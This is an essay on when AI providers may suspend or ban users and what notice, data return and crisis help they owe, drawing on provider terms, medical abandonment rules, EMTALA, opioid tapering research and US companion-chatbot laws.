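# When an AI provider may cut off a user, and what process it owes

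## What it means to cut off a user, and what the contract allows

Providers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that run AI services and control who may use them. People use these services to write, program, keep notes, ask for advice and hold long conversations. A provider can warn a user, remove a feature, suspend an account or ban the person permanently, for reasons ranging from suspected crime to concern for the user's own health. When a provider may do this, and what it then owes the user, matters more as people keep more of their work, money and relationships in these accounts.

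On 23 October 2026 OpenAI closed the account of a security researcher who posts on X as log4j, citing "cyber abuse". He had used OpenAI's services to study the software of a Samsung television he owned, and had published a write-up two days earlier. He also lost about $500 in prepaid credit, according to 新智元's *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026), a report in the Chinese technology press. OpenAI's terms forbid users to reverse engineer its own models, but not televisions. Koebler (2026), in *'Reverse Engineer Anything'*, quotes an OpenAI engineer, Tarun Gogineni, who wrote that such blocks were "mostly accidental" and came from "difficult decision boundaries". Eleven days after the ban, OpenAI told log4j that it had "incorrectly deactivated" the account, apologised and restored his access.

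### From a warning to a ban

A warning leaves the user's account and access unchanged. Anthropic sends one when it believes that a user's prompts to Claude, its AI model, break its rules. For developers who connect their own software to Claude, it bases warnings on the amount of rule-breaking it sees across the whole account. OpenAI sets a deadline in some of its warnings, and a user who does not correct the problem in time may lose the account.

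A restriction, such as a usage limit or the loss of one feature, takes away only part of the service. The user keeps their stored conversations and can continue with other work. The harm depends on what the person uses the service for. Losing help with code is a nuisance to someone who mostly drafts letters, but it may keep a programmer from working for a week.

A cut-off here is any decision that ends a user's access, temporarily or permanently. A cut-off that is temporary or awaiting review is a suspension, which need not imply that the user did anything wrong. OpenAI may suspend an account because it suspects that an intruder has taken it over. Customers in Italy who do not verify their age within 60 days lose access until they do. Anthropic sometimes pauses a whole organisation over "unusual activity", so a member whose own account is in good standing can lose access to the shared workspace.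 A suspended user mostly loses time, but for someone with paid work due on Friday, that can do as much harm as losing access permanently.

A ban is a cut-off meant to be permanent. Anthropic alone banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, by its own count, according to 新智元's *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026). A banned user loses the current conversation and the paid subscription, and may lose the stored history too. In early November 2026 several ChatGPT users, including some paying $200 a month, complained online that their accounts had been suddenly deactivated, in some cases without notice. One had kept notes and a diary in ChatGPT and could no longer reach them after a failed appeal, according to 凤凰网科技's *ChatGPT突现账号停用风波 含200美元Pro用户在内多人被封* (2026). These are the users' own versions of events, and OpenAI may have had grounds it did not make public. Anthropic lets banned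 users log in to export their data or delete the account, though it may limit what they can export, depending on the violation. A provider can evidently stop someone from using a model without also withholding their data.

A companion character is harder to return to a user, because it depends on a particular model as well as on the saved history. Some users talk for months with a character that has its own name and manner. An export gives them a transcript, which another service may not be able to turn into something familiar. The transcript may be worth very little to a dependent user, meaning one who would suffer serious loss if access ended suddenly.

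### Four reasons for ending access

Misuse is use that the provider's rules or the law forbid, usually because it may harm others. A provider that cuts off a user for misuse is relying on a claim about what the user did, so it has to get its facts right. A user who did not do it, as in log4j's case, has a complete defence. Providers also need to justify the rules themselves, since they keep adding to them. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) gathered the company's scattered rules on fake accounts and influence campaigns, which plainly harm other people, into one section. The update also addressed abusive behaviour toward Anthropic's own models, and a ban for insulting Claude would need some justification other than protecting third parties.

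Unsafe reliance is use that appears to harm the user, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot or delusions that the chatbot reinforces. It breaks no rule, so even perfect evidence of what the user typed would not settle whether the provider should act. The provider is intervening for the user's own good, often against their wishes, so it has to show that ending access will do the user more good than harm. This is hard to show because suddenly losing a service may badly hurt someone who relies on it heavily.

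When a provider cuts off a user to protect other people, the justification is a prediction. In April 2026 a California judge, Harold Kahn, ordered OpenAI to keep a man's ChatGPT account locked until 6 May, when the court would consider a longer injunction, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The man's former girlfriend had sued OpenAI. She alleged that he had used the chatbot to harass and humiliate her while it fed his delusions about her, and that his recent release from a mental health facility put her in immediate danger. Her safety was the reason for the lock, although she was not a party to his contract with OpenAI. A temporary order like this rests on risk and requires no final finding of guilt, so the user cannot fully answer it by saying he has broken no rule. Evidence that the danger has passed would answer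 it. Predictions also become outdated, which is a reason to set an end date, as Kahn did.

The allegations in the California case fit all three descriptions, because harassment is misuse, the delusions point to unsafe reliance, and the woman feared for her safety. The provider still has to know which reason it is acting on, because the reason determines how long the measure should last and what would justify lifting it. A ban for serious misuse might be permanent. A lock that protects a threatened person is justified only while the threat lasts, and a limit imposed for the user's own benefit only while it benefits them.

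A provider that cuts off users for business reasons isn't accusing them of anything. It may retire an old model, close a product or leave a country, and all the affected users lose access together. Individual hearings would make little sense, since the decision doesn't depend on facts about any one user. But the provider usually picks the date, so it can seldom claim that it had no time to give notice.

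### What the consumer terms provide

Three documents govern cutting off an individual customer in the United States: OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), effective 1 January 2026; Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), effective 8 October 2025; and Google's general terms of service (2026), effective 30 July 2026.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds for ending access | Breach of the terms or usage policies; legal duty; use that "could cause risk or harm" to OpenAI, its users or anyone else | Belief that the user breached the terms; legal duty; for subscriptions, "any other reason" | Material or repeated breach; legal duty; conduct that causes harm or liability |
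| Notice before a cut-off for breach | None promised | None required: the company may act "at any time without notice" | "When reasonably possible", with the reason and a chance to respond, subject to exceptions |
| Refund after a cut-off | None, unless the law requires one | None after a breach; pro rata if the company ends a subscription for another reason | No refund clause in the general terms |
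| If the company closes a service | Advance notice and a refund for prepaid, unused services | The company will "strive" to give reasonable notice | Reasonable notice except in urgent cases, and a chance to export content |

Small differences in wording affect when each provider may cut off a user. Anthropic needs only to "believe" that a breach occurred, while OpenAI must "determine" that one did, though its terms state no standard for deciding. Google's terms are stricter on paper. The breach must be material or repeated, and the conduct must actually cause harm or liability, whereas under OpenAI's clause it is enough that the conduct "could" do so.

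None of the three contracts has a clause written for unsafe reliance, but all of them allow a cut-off on that ground. OpenAI's clause on risk to "our users" is broad enough to include the user being cut off. Google could rely on its conduct rules, which tell people not to harm others or themselves. Anthropic can end a subscription for any reason, and it refunds the unused part of the fee to a customer who subscribed through its website, unless the customer was banned for misuse.

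Google makes the most generous promise of notice, but the exceptions are broad. It may skip notice if giving it would cause harm or liability to anyone, break the law or an enforcement order, or compromise an investigation or the security or operation of its services. Most bans for hacking or fraud would meet at least one of those conditions. Google's additional terms for Google One, a paid subscription, apply a separate refund policy and send the customer to whichever seller took the payment.

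OpenAI offers customers in Europe a better contract than the same kind of customer gets in the United States. Under its *Europe Terms of Use*, which cover the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, the company must act "reasonably and objectively" when it decides that a ground for termination exists. It must also make reasonable efforts to notify people before it closes their accounts, so that they can export their data. It may withhold that notice if giving it would be inappropriate or unlawful, or if it reasonably believes that continued access would cause damage. Customers who change their minds within 14 days of a purchase can get a prorated refund. OpenAI's US terms don't promise advance notice, but its European terms make it difficult to argue that such notice is unworkable for a chatbot with so many users.

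A user who thinks the provider got it wrong can appeal to the company. Beyond that, the American terms limit the company's legal exposure. OpenAI sends most disputes to private arbitration unless the customer opts out within 30 days of opening the account. As far as the law allows, it excludes liability for lost data and lost profits, and caps the rest at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months or $100, whichever is greater. Someone who had paid $200 a month for a year could recover at most $2,400, even if the lost work was worth more. Anthropic's cap is the greater of six months' payments or $100, and Google's is the greater of twelve months' payments or $200.

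### Brunell v. OpenAI

On 4 March 2026 Seth Brunell, a Vermont man without a lawyer, filed three emergency motions to stop OpenAI from altering its AI software, which is help that no contract of this kind offers. He said he had found four entities in the software, named Alara, Lyra, Kael and Ember, and that the planned changes would harm or destroy them. He wanted a temporary restraining order *ex parte*, meaning before the court had heard from OpenAI. Judge Daniel Richardson of the Vermont Superior Court refused the same day in *Seth Brunell v. Open AI Opco, LLC* (2026).

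The first obstacle was standing, the rule that a person who sues must have personally suffered a particular injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. Brunell's motions rested mainly on injury to the four entities. Richardson called the question of whether the chat logs were evidence of autonomous beings "substantial" but did not decide it. He noted that Brunell had presumed that the entities were autonomous and had free will, that their rights were strong enough to override OpenAI's control of its own software, that they could appoint a representative, and that they had appointed him. Even if a court accepted all of this, Brunell would still have been a non-lawyer bringing claims for others, which the rules do not allow.

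That left the harm to Brunell himself. An emergency order requires immediate and irreparable injury, roughly the kind that a later award of money cannot make good. In a footnote, Richardson wrote that Brunell's ability to use OpenAI's platform was, strictly speaking, "a contract matter", and that Brunell appeared to have lost income from a disrupted source but had given no evidence of it. A court can award money for lost income at the end of a case.

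The ruling is narrower than the phrase "contract matter" may suggest. Brunell was objecting to a change in the product, not to a ban. The judge was deciding only whether to act without hearing from OpenAI, and he said he would set a hearing on a preliminary injunction once Brunell had formally served the company. Richardson noted Brunell's claim that losing contact with the entities would cause harm, but he treated Brunell's own injury as financial. A user who proved a different loss, such as a diary with no other copy or a collapse in health after a sudden ban, would raise a harder question about irreparable harm. She would still have to show that she was likely to win on the merits, and the American terms give her few grounds for that.

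### What the contract leaves open

Under its American terms, OpenAI did not have to give log4j notice and could decide for itself whether he had broken a rule, but it apologised to him anyway. The more natural reading is that OpenAI thought it had treated him wrongly, though it may only have been trying to keep customers happy after a week of bad publicity online. On the other side, he had agreed to the terms, other companies sell similar tools, and a provider that had to argue with every fraudster before closing an account would protect nobody. Those are good reasons to give providers a wide legal power, but they do not settle whether a company that may legally end access at will can still wrong the user by doing so.

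Other fields have long dealt with this kind of power. A doctor may usually end a relationship with a patient, but must not drop someone who still needs care without giving them enough notice to find another clinician. In an emergency, a hospital may have to treat someone it could otherwise turn away. Due process is the notice and hearing owed to a person before or after an authority takes something from them. In American law it chiefly restrains governments, but the reasons behind it may also apply to a company that closes millions of accounts.

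## How doctors may end care of a patient

A doctor can usually turn away a stranger who asks for an appointment, but cannot simply stop treating an existing patient. The American Medical Association (AMA), a professional body for US doctors, covers both situations in its Code of Medical Ethics. Opinion 1.1.2, in the AMA's *Opinions on Patient-Physician Relationships* (2016), allows doctors to decline a person whose problem lies outside their competence, whose care would seriously compromise that of other patients, or who is abusive. It forbids them to discriminate on grounds such as race or gender, and requires them to help in a medical emergency.

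The AMA's Opinion 1.1.5, *Terminating a Patient-Physician Relationship*, requires a doctor who is considering withdrawing from a patient's care to give notice early enough for the patient to find another doctor, and to help transfer the care when appropriate. Doctors should also warn patients at the start about anything foreseeable that might interrupt care. Opinion 1.1.3 frames the same duty as a patient's right to continuity of care, under which a doctor will not stop treatment the patient still needs without sufficient notice and reasonable help in making other arrangements. Patients also have a right to copies or summaries of their records.

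*Right to Choose Patients and Duty Not to Neglect* (Lagay, 2001) traces this asymmetry to 1912. In its first code, from 1847, the AMA told doctors not to abandon incurable patients but did not explicitly give doctors the right to choose whom to treat. The 1912 revision added that right and required doctors to give notice before withdrawing, whatever the reason. In a 1936 pamphlet, the AMA defended doctors' freedom to choose patients as the counterpart of patients' freedom to choose a doctor. It said doctors' freedom to choose set them apart from "common carriers", businesses such as railways that have to serve the general public.

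Ending a patient's care differs from declining to take a new patient because patients come to rely on a doctor who accepts them. A person who is turned away is no worse off and keeps looking. But a patient who has seen the same doctor for five years has stopped looking, has told that doctor things no other doctor knows, and may be halfway through a treatment that is dangerous to interrupt.

### Abandonment and the thirty-day letter

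A doctor who stops treating a patient too abruptly may face a negligence claim for patient abandonment. Under California's standard jury instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 509. Abandonment of Patient* (2023), the plaintiff must prove that the doctor withdrew from the patient's care and that the doctor did not give enough notice for the patient to find another practitioner. The doctor has a defence if the patient agreed to the withdrawal or declined further care. Neither element concerns the doctor's motive, so the notice requirement is the same whether the reason for leaving is excellent or petty.

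An abandonment claim also requires that the doctor had accepted the patient. In the California Court of Appeal's *Zannini v. Liker* (2022), a patient who was partially quadriplegic after surgery wanted the jury to consider abandonment, and the court agreed with the trial judge that the evidence did not support it. According to a law firm's summary, Severson's *Torts, Medical Malpractice, Abandonment of Patient, Reliance on Other’s Good Conduct*, this was because emergency room staff had treated the patient, while the defendant had only given advice. The defendant left the hospital before the next doctor arrived, but he had never taken on the patient's care.

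Sufficient notice usually means about thirty days. HCMS's *Patient-Physician Relationship*, guidance for doctors in Texas, gives thirty days as an example of a reasonable period. The Wyoming Board of Medicine's *Termination of physician-patient relationship; Closure of practice* requires at least thirty days' notice and a letter sent by certified mail. Under a State of Ohio rule, the doctor must promise in the letter to provide emergency treatment and access to services for up to thirty days, unless the patient has been disruptive or threatening. OSBOE's *Policy for Termination of Care*, from the board that licenses osteopathic doctors in Oklahoma, also requires the doctor to promise not to reduce any opioid or other controlled prescription during the notice period. Without that promise, a doctor could give the required notice and still cause the harm that notice is meant to prevent.

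### Reasons, warnings and difficult patients

American doctors have wide freedom over their reasons for ending a patient's care. HCMS tells Texas doctors that they need not give the patient a reason, and that risk managers generally advise against giving one unless the doctor can state it briefly, clearly and objectively. Under the HCMS guidance, a doctor may first counsel a patient who ignores medical advice or misses appointments, and should check that the patient is not in an acute phase of care. Dismissal for unpaid bills should be a last resort, and a doctor may not withhold a copy of the records because the patient owes money.

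The General Medical Council, which regulates doctors in Britain, says in *Ending your professional relationship with a patient* (2024) that a doctor should end the relationship only when trust has broken down so far that good care is no longer possible. Its examples include violence, theft, sexual behaviour toward the doctor and persistently unreasonable conduct. Before deciding, the doctor should warn the patient that dismissal is being considered and explain why, try to repair the relationship, and consult an experienced colleague, an employer or the body that contracts for the service. The doctor can skip the warning if the patient has been violent or has made people fear for their safety. A doctor who goes ahead must give the patient the reasons, in writing where practical, pass on the records without delay, and make sure further care is arranged for patients who cannot arrange it themselves.

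The prior warning is the biggest difference between the two countries. It gives the patient a chance to stay by changing the behaviour or showing that the doctor has misunderstood it, whereas thirty days' notice of a final decision only gives the patient time to find another doctor.

Professional guidance prohibits some reasons for ending care. The GMC forbids ending a relationship solely because the patient complained or because the treatment is expensive. The AMA forbids doing so solely because the patient consulted a doctor whom the first had not recommended. Dismissing patients for these reasons would punish them for looking after their own interests or for having an illness that is expensive to treat. British doctors also may not refuse or delay treatment because they think the patient's choices contributed to the illness.

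The American rule on rude or bigoted patients is closer to the British one. The AMA's *Discrimination & Disruptive Behavior by Patients*, Opinion 1.2.2, asks doctors to look for the cause of the behaviour, including any treatable condition. If a patient threatens the safety of staff or other patients, the doctor should calm the situation or remove the threat, whatever the cause. But the doctor should end the relationship only if the patient will not change behaviour that is "within the patient's control". That phrase, which was not in the 2016 text, protects a patient who shouts at nurses because of delirium, but not one who does so out of contempt.

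### Payton v. Weaver

Brenda Payton, a 35-year-old woman in Oakland, needed dialysis two or three times a week to stay alive. Her kidney specialist, John Weaver, had treated her since 1975. According to the California Court of Appeal in *Payton v. Weaver* (1982), she missed appointments, ignored her diet, used barbiturates and sometimes arrived drunk or drugged. She screamed at staff, bothered other patients and at least once pulled the needle from the shunt in her leg, spraying blood. The clinic treated several patients at a time on one machine, so they were all exposed to this.

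Weaver gave notice three times. In December 1978 he wrote that he would no longer allow Payton's treatment at the clinic, but he kept providing dialysis on an emergency basis for several months. He wrote again in April 1979. Payton sued, and they settled, with Weaver agreeing to continue treatment if she kept her appointments, stayed off drugs and alcohol, followed her diet and cooperated with staff. They later added counselling to the conditions. In March 1980 Weaver told her that she had kept none of these promises and that he was ending treatment. This time he enclosed a list of dialysis providers in San Francisco and the East Bay and offered to work with her lawyer to find her a place.

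She sued again and lost. The trial court found that she had knowingly and intentionally broken every condition, and that Weaver had given sufficient notice. The appeal court agreed that he had met all his obligations. Two other hospitals had refused to admit her to their regular dialysis programmes, and the court held that a state law on emergency care did not oblige them to provide lifelong treatment for a chronic disease. Court orders made Weaver continue Payton's dialysis during the appeal, so he was still responsible for her in 1982, more than three years after his first letter. Thaddeus Pope, who teaches health law, lists the case as an example of "good termination" in his *Treatment Relationship Reading Packet*.

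Weaver had to give Payton notice and help her look for another provider, but he did not have to find one. Someone who depends on a treatment to live can therefore end up with no provider obliged to give it. The judges were uncomfortable with this and discussed whether a conservator, a person with legal authority over Payton's care, might get her into a closed psychiatric facility where treatment could continue.

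The court also suggested that a hospital with a scarce resource needed to preserve life might be a "public service enterprise" that may not turn people away arbitrarily. The providers in an area might then have a "collective responsibility" to share difficult patients over time, so that no single clinic carried the whole burden. The court did not apply this idea to Payton, because the record did not show how far the hospitals in the case were the only ones available to her, and the judges thought her behaviour justified refusal by all of them, separately or together. The suggestion is not binding, but it addresses a problem that individual notice cannot solve, since a list of other providers is little use to a patient they all refuse.

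### What the opioid studies found

The rules on notice are based on the assumption that stopping treatment suddenly can hurt patients. Opioid prescribing provides a lot of evidence on this, because in the 2010s American doctors, worried about overdoses, began cutting many long-term patients' doses.

Oliva, Bowe and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between stopping prescriptions for opioids, length of opioid treatment*, followed 1,394,102 patients of the US veterans' health system who had opioid prescriptions between October 2012 and September 2014. Of these, 2,887 died of overdose or suicide. They compared the death rate after patients stopped opioids with the rate while patients continued, adjusting for other differences. Among patients who had taken opioids for 30 days or less, the rate after stopping was 1.67 times as high. The ratio rose with the length of treatment, to 6.77 for patients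 treated for more than 400 days. The absolute risk was still low. In slides presenting the study, Oliva and Trafton (2023), in *Data and Design*, put deaths in the first 25 days at 104 per 100,000 patients in the longest-treated group, or about one in a thousand.

Alicia Agnoli and colleagues studied smaller reductions. The Psychiatric News Alert's *Opioid Tapering Associated With Increased Risks of Overdose, Mental Health Crises* (2021) reports that they used insurance claims from 113,618 patients who had been on stable, fairly high doses for at least a year. They defined tapering as a cut of 15% or more within 60 days. After a taper, there were 9.3 emergency or hospital visits for overdose or withdrawal per 100 patients per year, compared with 5.5 without one. The rate of visits for a mental health crisis was 7.6, compared with 3.3. Faster cuts and higher starting doses were associated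 with greater risk. Agnoli told UC Davis Health, in *Is reducing opioids for pain patients linked to higher rates of overdose* (2021), that patients need significant support to reduce their doses safely.

Neither study isolates the effect of stopping abruptly. Oliva's team did not know why patients stopped or how quickly, and Agnoli's tapered patients had more overdoses, depression and anxiety even before their doses fell. Doctors often cut a dose because they suspect that a patient is misusing the drug, and misuse can itself lead to overdose. Statistical adjustment removes only the differences that appear in the records. *Long-term Risk of Overdose or Mental Health Crisis After Opioid Dose Tapering* (Fenton, Magnan and colleagues, 2022) partly avoided this problem by comparing 19,377 patients before and after tapering. Rates of overdose and mental health crisis were still more than 50% higher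 one to two years after the taper began. However, a patient's life may have been getting worse for reasons that also prompted the taper.

Timing can also bias studies that use pharmacy records. Researchers learn that a patient is tapering only when later refills get smaller, so a patient who dies before collecting those refills may end up in the wrong group. The National Academies' *Veterans, Prescription Opioids and Benzodiazepines, and Mortality, 2007–2019* (2025) warns that this error can be large enough to reverse a result. After reviewing 31 studies, its committee concluded that another analysis of existing records was unlikely to settle whether tapering causes deaths.

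Larochelle, Lodi and colleagues (2022), in *Comparative Effectiveness of Opioid Tapering or Abrupt Discontinuation vs No Dosage Change*, tried to deal with both problems by excluding patients with signs of misuse and making three copies of each patient's record, one for each possible course of treatment. They dropped a copy once the prescriptions no longer matched that copy's treatment. Over about eleven months, 0.96% of patients on a stable dose had an overdose or a suicidal episode, compared with 1.10% after tapering and 1.28% after an abrupt stop. The difference for tapering was statistically significant, while the larger difference for stopping abruptly was not. But only 1.8% of the treatment episodes ended abruptly, so the study could not rule out either no effect or a serious one.

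*Association Between Opioid Dosage Tapering and Opioid Overdose* (Zhou, Pak and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite pattern. It followed 12,866 people who had recently started long-term, high-dose treatment at Kaiser Permanente, a health system with a programme for reducing opioids safely. Those who began tapering within three months had about half the overdose rate of those who did not. The programme's support may explain this, or newer patients may have been less dependent. Only 75 patients overdosed, so the estimate is very uncertain.

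I would not apply any of these numbers to chatbots, because opioids create physical dependence and losing an account does not cause drug withdrawal.

An AI provider that studied its own cut-offs would face the same difficulty, because the users it removes for worrying behaviour are often already heading for a crisis. It could not assume that the cut-off caused what followed, or that ending a risky activity was the safe choice.

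### How far a provider resembles a doctor

Much of what justifies the doctor's duty of notice also applies to AI providers. A company that sells a monthly subscription to a product that remembers past conversations invites people to rely on it. The company also holds their history and knows far more than they do about how the system works, when it will change and what might trigger a ban. The ChatGPT user who lost access to a diary after a failed appeal was rather like a patient whose doctor has kept the chart.

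Providers of general assistants can largely answer that they never undertook to care for anyone. Doctors accept a duty to put the patient's welfare ahead of their own interests, and nothing in the consumer terms of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google resembles that. *Zannini* supports this answer, since even a doctor who gives advice about a patient has not necessarily taken the patient on. Likewise, a company whose chatbot answers a question about a rash has given the user information but has not taken them on as a patient. The answer is much weaker for a company that sells an app as a therapist or a companion, because its customers are paying for a continuing relationship.

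Providers also open an account for almost anyone who accepts the terms, whereas doctors select their patients. This makes providers look more like the railways in the AMA's 1936 pamphlet. Opening an account shows little commitment to the individual, but a business that accepts nearly everyone has a weaker claim to the doctor's freedom to refuse. Still, the judges in *Payton* had in mind a scarce resource needed to preserve life, while general chatbots are not scarce and most people don't need one to survive.

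Scale makes some duties impractical. Anthropic's 11.4 million bans in half a year come to about 63,000 a day, and no company could have its staff discuss each one with an experienced colleague, as the GMC asks doctors to do. But software can send a notice and a download link to 63,000 people almost as easily as to one. Having millions of users therefore excuses a provider from giving routine cases individual human attention, but from very few other duties.

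The AMA's standard requires only enough notice to find a replacement, so the notice a user needs would also depend on what rival services exist. A programmer who can open an account with a competitor the same afternoon may need hardly any, but a person attached to a companion character that exists on only one service may find no replacement, however long the notice.

Fraudsters and hackers may hide their identity and come back under a new name, and thirty days' notice would give them more time to do harm. Medicine also has exceptions for dangerous patients. Ohio lifts the promise of continued access for threatening patients, and the GMC allows immediate removal after violence. But a doctor has usually seen the violence or heard about it from staff, whereas a provider often infers misuse from patterns in text and can get it wrong, as OpenAI did with log4j.

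The AMA's test for doctors who object to a treatment on grounds of conscience also helps to sort these cases. Under Opinion 1.1.7, a doctor's obligations are stronger toward an existing patient, especially one of long standing, when refusal would foreseeably cause imminent harm, and when the patient cannot reasonably get treatment elsewhere. None of these conditions depends on a medical licence. Users of a coding assistant will rarely meet more than the first, but a dependent user of a companion app may meet all three.

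### Which duties carry over

Returning the user's records is the easiest duty to defend, and it applies to every kind of AI service. It takes little work, and doctors must hand over records even to patients who owe them money, so a ban for breaking the rules is a poor reason to withhold a user's diary. A provider may hold back material that is itself dangerous, such as working malware.

AI providers should also give notice, but its length should depend on the service. For a general assistant, a few days would usually be enough to export files and set up a replacement. An app that sells companionship or therapy should give weeks, and should not quietly degrade the service during that time, for the same reason that Oklahoma forbids cutting a dose during the notice period. A provider that retires a product for business reasons has no fraud to guard against, so it should follow the GMC's rule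 for a doctor closing a practice, which is to tell people in advance and make sure that their records and any continuing care are dealt with. It should also tell users when they sign up that the product may one day disappear, as the AMA asks doctors to tell patients about foreseeable interruptions.

A warning before a cut-off makes sense when the user could correct the behaviour and the delay would not endanger anyone. On any service, this includes many people who have misunderstood a rule. Medicine gives less support for a duty to explain the decision, because British doctors must give reasons while Texas doctors are often told not to. The argument that providers owe users reasons therefore has to rest on due process.

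Helping a user find another source of care is mainly a job for AI services that provide therapy or manage a health condition. With the user's consent, such a service should be able to transfer them to a human clinician, along with a usable record of what has happened so far. A companion app may have nobody to transfer the user to, and sometimes the relationship itself is harming the user. Therapists face a similar problem when treatment starts to harm a client, and prolonging the relationship to end it gradually is not always kinder.

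## What is owed in an emergency, even to someone who can be excluded

A doctor owes notice only to patients the doctor has accepted, but an American hospital with an emergency department has a duty to anyone who comes in, including strangers, people who cannot pay and people it has banned from the building. The Emergency Medical Treatment and Labor Act (EMTALA), which Congress passed in 1986, imposes this duty. A House committee had been "greatly concerned" by reports that emergency rooms were turning away uninsured patients, according to a history of the Act by the Georgetown Center for Children and Families (2026). The Act binds hospitals that take part in Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and disabled people. Most US hospitals do, according to *You have rights in an emergency room under EMTALA*, a guide from CMS, the federal agency that runs the programme.

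### What a hospital must do

The Act, reproduced in the Social Security Administration's *Examination and Treatment for Emergency Medical Conditions and Women in Labor*, requires a hospital to screen anyone who comes to the emergency department and asks for treatment, to find out whether they have an emergency. CMS's guidelines for inspectors add that a person need not ask if a "prudent layperson" would conclude from their appearance or behaviour that they need care. The hospital must screen everyone with the same symptoms in the same way, and logging a person's arrival does not count as screening. A hospital that uses all its resources and still gets the diagnosis wrong has not broken the screening rule.

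An emergency medical condition is one with acute symptoms so severe that going without immediate care could reasonably be expected to seriously endanger the person's health or seriously impair a bodily function or organ. A woman in labour also qualifies if there is no time to move her safely. CMS includes people who express suicidal thoughts, if staff determine they are a danger to themselves.

If there is an emergency, the hospital must stabilise the patient, which means treating them until moving or discharging them is unlikely to make the condition materially worse. The hospital does not have to cure the condition. In CMS's example, staff relieve a man's asthma attack with oxygen and medication. He still has asthma, but the hospital's duty under EMTALA is over.

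Suicidal patients are harder to classify. CMS's guidelines treat psychiatric patients as stable when they are "protected and prevented from injuring" themselves or others. But Bloomberg Law's *When is a Psychiatric Patient Stable under Federal Law, EMTALA?* (2018) reports that two federal officials told a 2017 meeting of emergency doctors that a suicidal patient remains unstable until no longer suicidal, and that the doctors in the room strongly disagreed. On the officials' view, the duty could last for weeks.

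Under EMTALA, a hospital may transfer an unstable patient only if the patient asks for this in writing after hearing the risks, or a clinician certifies that the likely benefits outweigh them. The hospital must also do what it can to reduce the risks, find a hospital that has room and agrees to take the patient, send the records, and use suitable staff and transport. If a patient refuses treatment after the hospital has offered it and explained the risks, the hospital has met its duty. The duty also ends if screening finds no emergency or if the hospital admits the patient in good faith. EMTALA does not entitle anyone to continuing care, and California's emergency-care law likewise did not entitle Brenda Payton to lifelong dialysis.

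Hospitals may ask for an insurance card, but may not delay screening or treatment to do so. A patient's past misconduct does not cancel the duty to screen and treat. *Civil Monetary Penalties from Violations of the Emergency Medical Treatment and Labor* (Ahmed, Reichert and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 260 federal penalties from 2002 to 2023 and found 15 in which patients arrived or left with police. One hospital paid $40,000 because a nurse had turned away a 59-year-old man whom paramedics brought from a county jail after a reported seizure. He had been aggressive to staff before, and the hospital had an order barring him from the premises.

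In two of the other cases, the behaviour that got a patient removed may have been a symptom. Police escorted out a woman with a headache who had become agitated in the waiting room. She was soon unresponsive in the car park, and another hospital diagnosed bacterial meningitis. Another patient, removed for "aggressive behaviors", came back five hours later in cardiac arrest and died. Since the study covered only cases that led to penalties, it cannot show how often patients removed for their behaviour come to harm.

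Hospitals can still exclude people from non-emergency care. Mass General Brigham's *Patient Code of Conduct* lets the hospital group ask patients who threaten or harass others to find care elsewhere, after giving them a chance to explain themselves. It also limits these patients' future non-emergency care. NeighborHealth's *Patient Code of Conduct* likewise exempts emergency treatment from its penalties. An institution can therefore ban someone permanently and still have a duty to help them in an emergency.

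### What AI providers do in a crisis

For an AI service, screening means noticing that a user may be suicidal. Anthropic runs automated systems in its consumer app that look for signs of suicide risk, including in fiction and in questions about helping someone else. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to read a request in light of earlier messages, because an ordinary question can mean something different after signs of distress. These systems respond to many conversations that a hospital would not call emergencies. That is reasonable when the response is a helpline number, which does little harm to someone who doesn't need it.

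The next step is basic safety information. When Anthropic's system detects a possible crisis, the app shows a banner with helplines for the user's region, such as 988, the US suicide and crisis line. It may also offer a digital safety plan, which Anthropic's *Crisis helpline support in Claude* describes as a short, personal plan for getting through suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT refers people in the United States to 988 and people in Britain to Samaritans, according to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*. OpenAI also trains ChatGPT to refuse to give instructions for suicide or self-harm.

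Both companies encourage users to contact another person, and OpenAI can sometimes contact someone for them. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets an adult nominate a friend or relative in advance. If automated monitoring detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways to start the conversation. Trained staff then review the case, aiming to do so in under an hour. If they agree that the risk is serious, OpenAI sends the contact a short message that includes none of the chat. According to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025), OpenAI was not referring self-harm cases to the police in September 2025, citing privacy.

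Two states require part of this by law. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) bars a company from letting a companion chatbot engage with users unless it has a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. The protocol must include a notice referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the company must publish the details. Inflection AI's *Crisis Prevention and Safety Protocol* (2025), for its chatbot Pi, is one protocol published as a result. People injured by a violation of the law can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

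New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025 (Mitrani, *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*). *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025) requires "reasonable efforts" to detect suicidal expressions, requires a referral, and lets the attorney general seek up to $15,000 a day for violations. It covers fewer products than California's law because it applies only to systems that, among other things, ask users unprompted questions about their emotions, and it exempts products designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help. A general assistant that can sustain a relationship could therefore fall under California's law but not New York's.

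Neither law requires a company to keep an account open. A company could show a user the helpline notice and suspend them a second later, after which they could not trigger another notice. Anthropic's protocol does not mention suspended users either.

This overlap is probably uncommon, but large providers should expect it. Engadget's *ChatGPT can reach out to a friend if you're at risk* reports that OpenAI told the BBC that more than a million of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users express suicidal thoughts, or about one in 800. Anthropic bans about 63,000 accounts each day, many of which may be fake or automated. If just a tenth belonged to ordinary people, and they expressed suicidal thoughts at the same rate as ChatGPT's users, about eight people banned each day would recently have done so.

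### A suspension in the middle of a crisis

Suppose a provider has caught a man using its chatbot to write phishing emails and has scheduled his account for automatic suspension at 9 p.m. At 8:50 p.m., he tells the chatbot that he plans to kill himself that night.

The software that suspends accounts should check for a recent crisis alert before it acts. Otherwise, one part of the company may detect the emergency while another closes the account. The user need not have asked for help, just as a patient need not ask for screening if the need is obvious.

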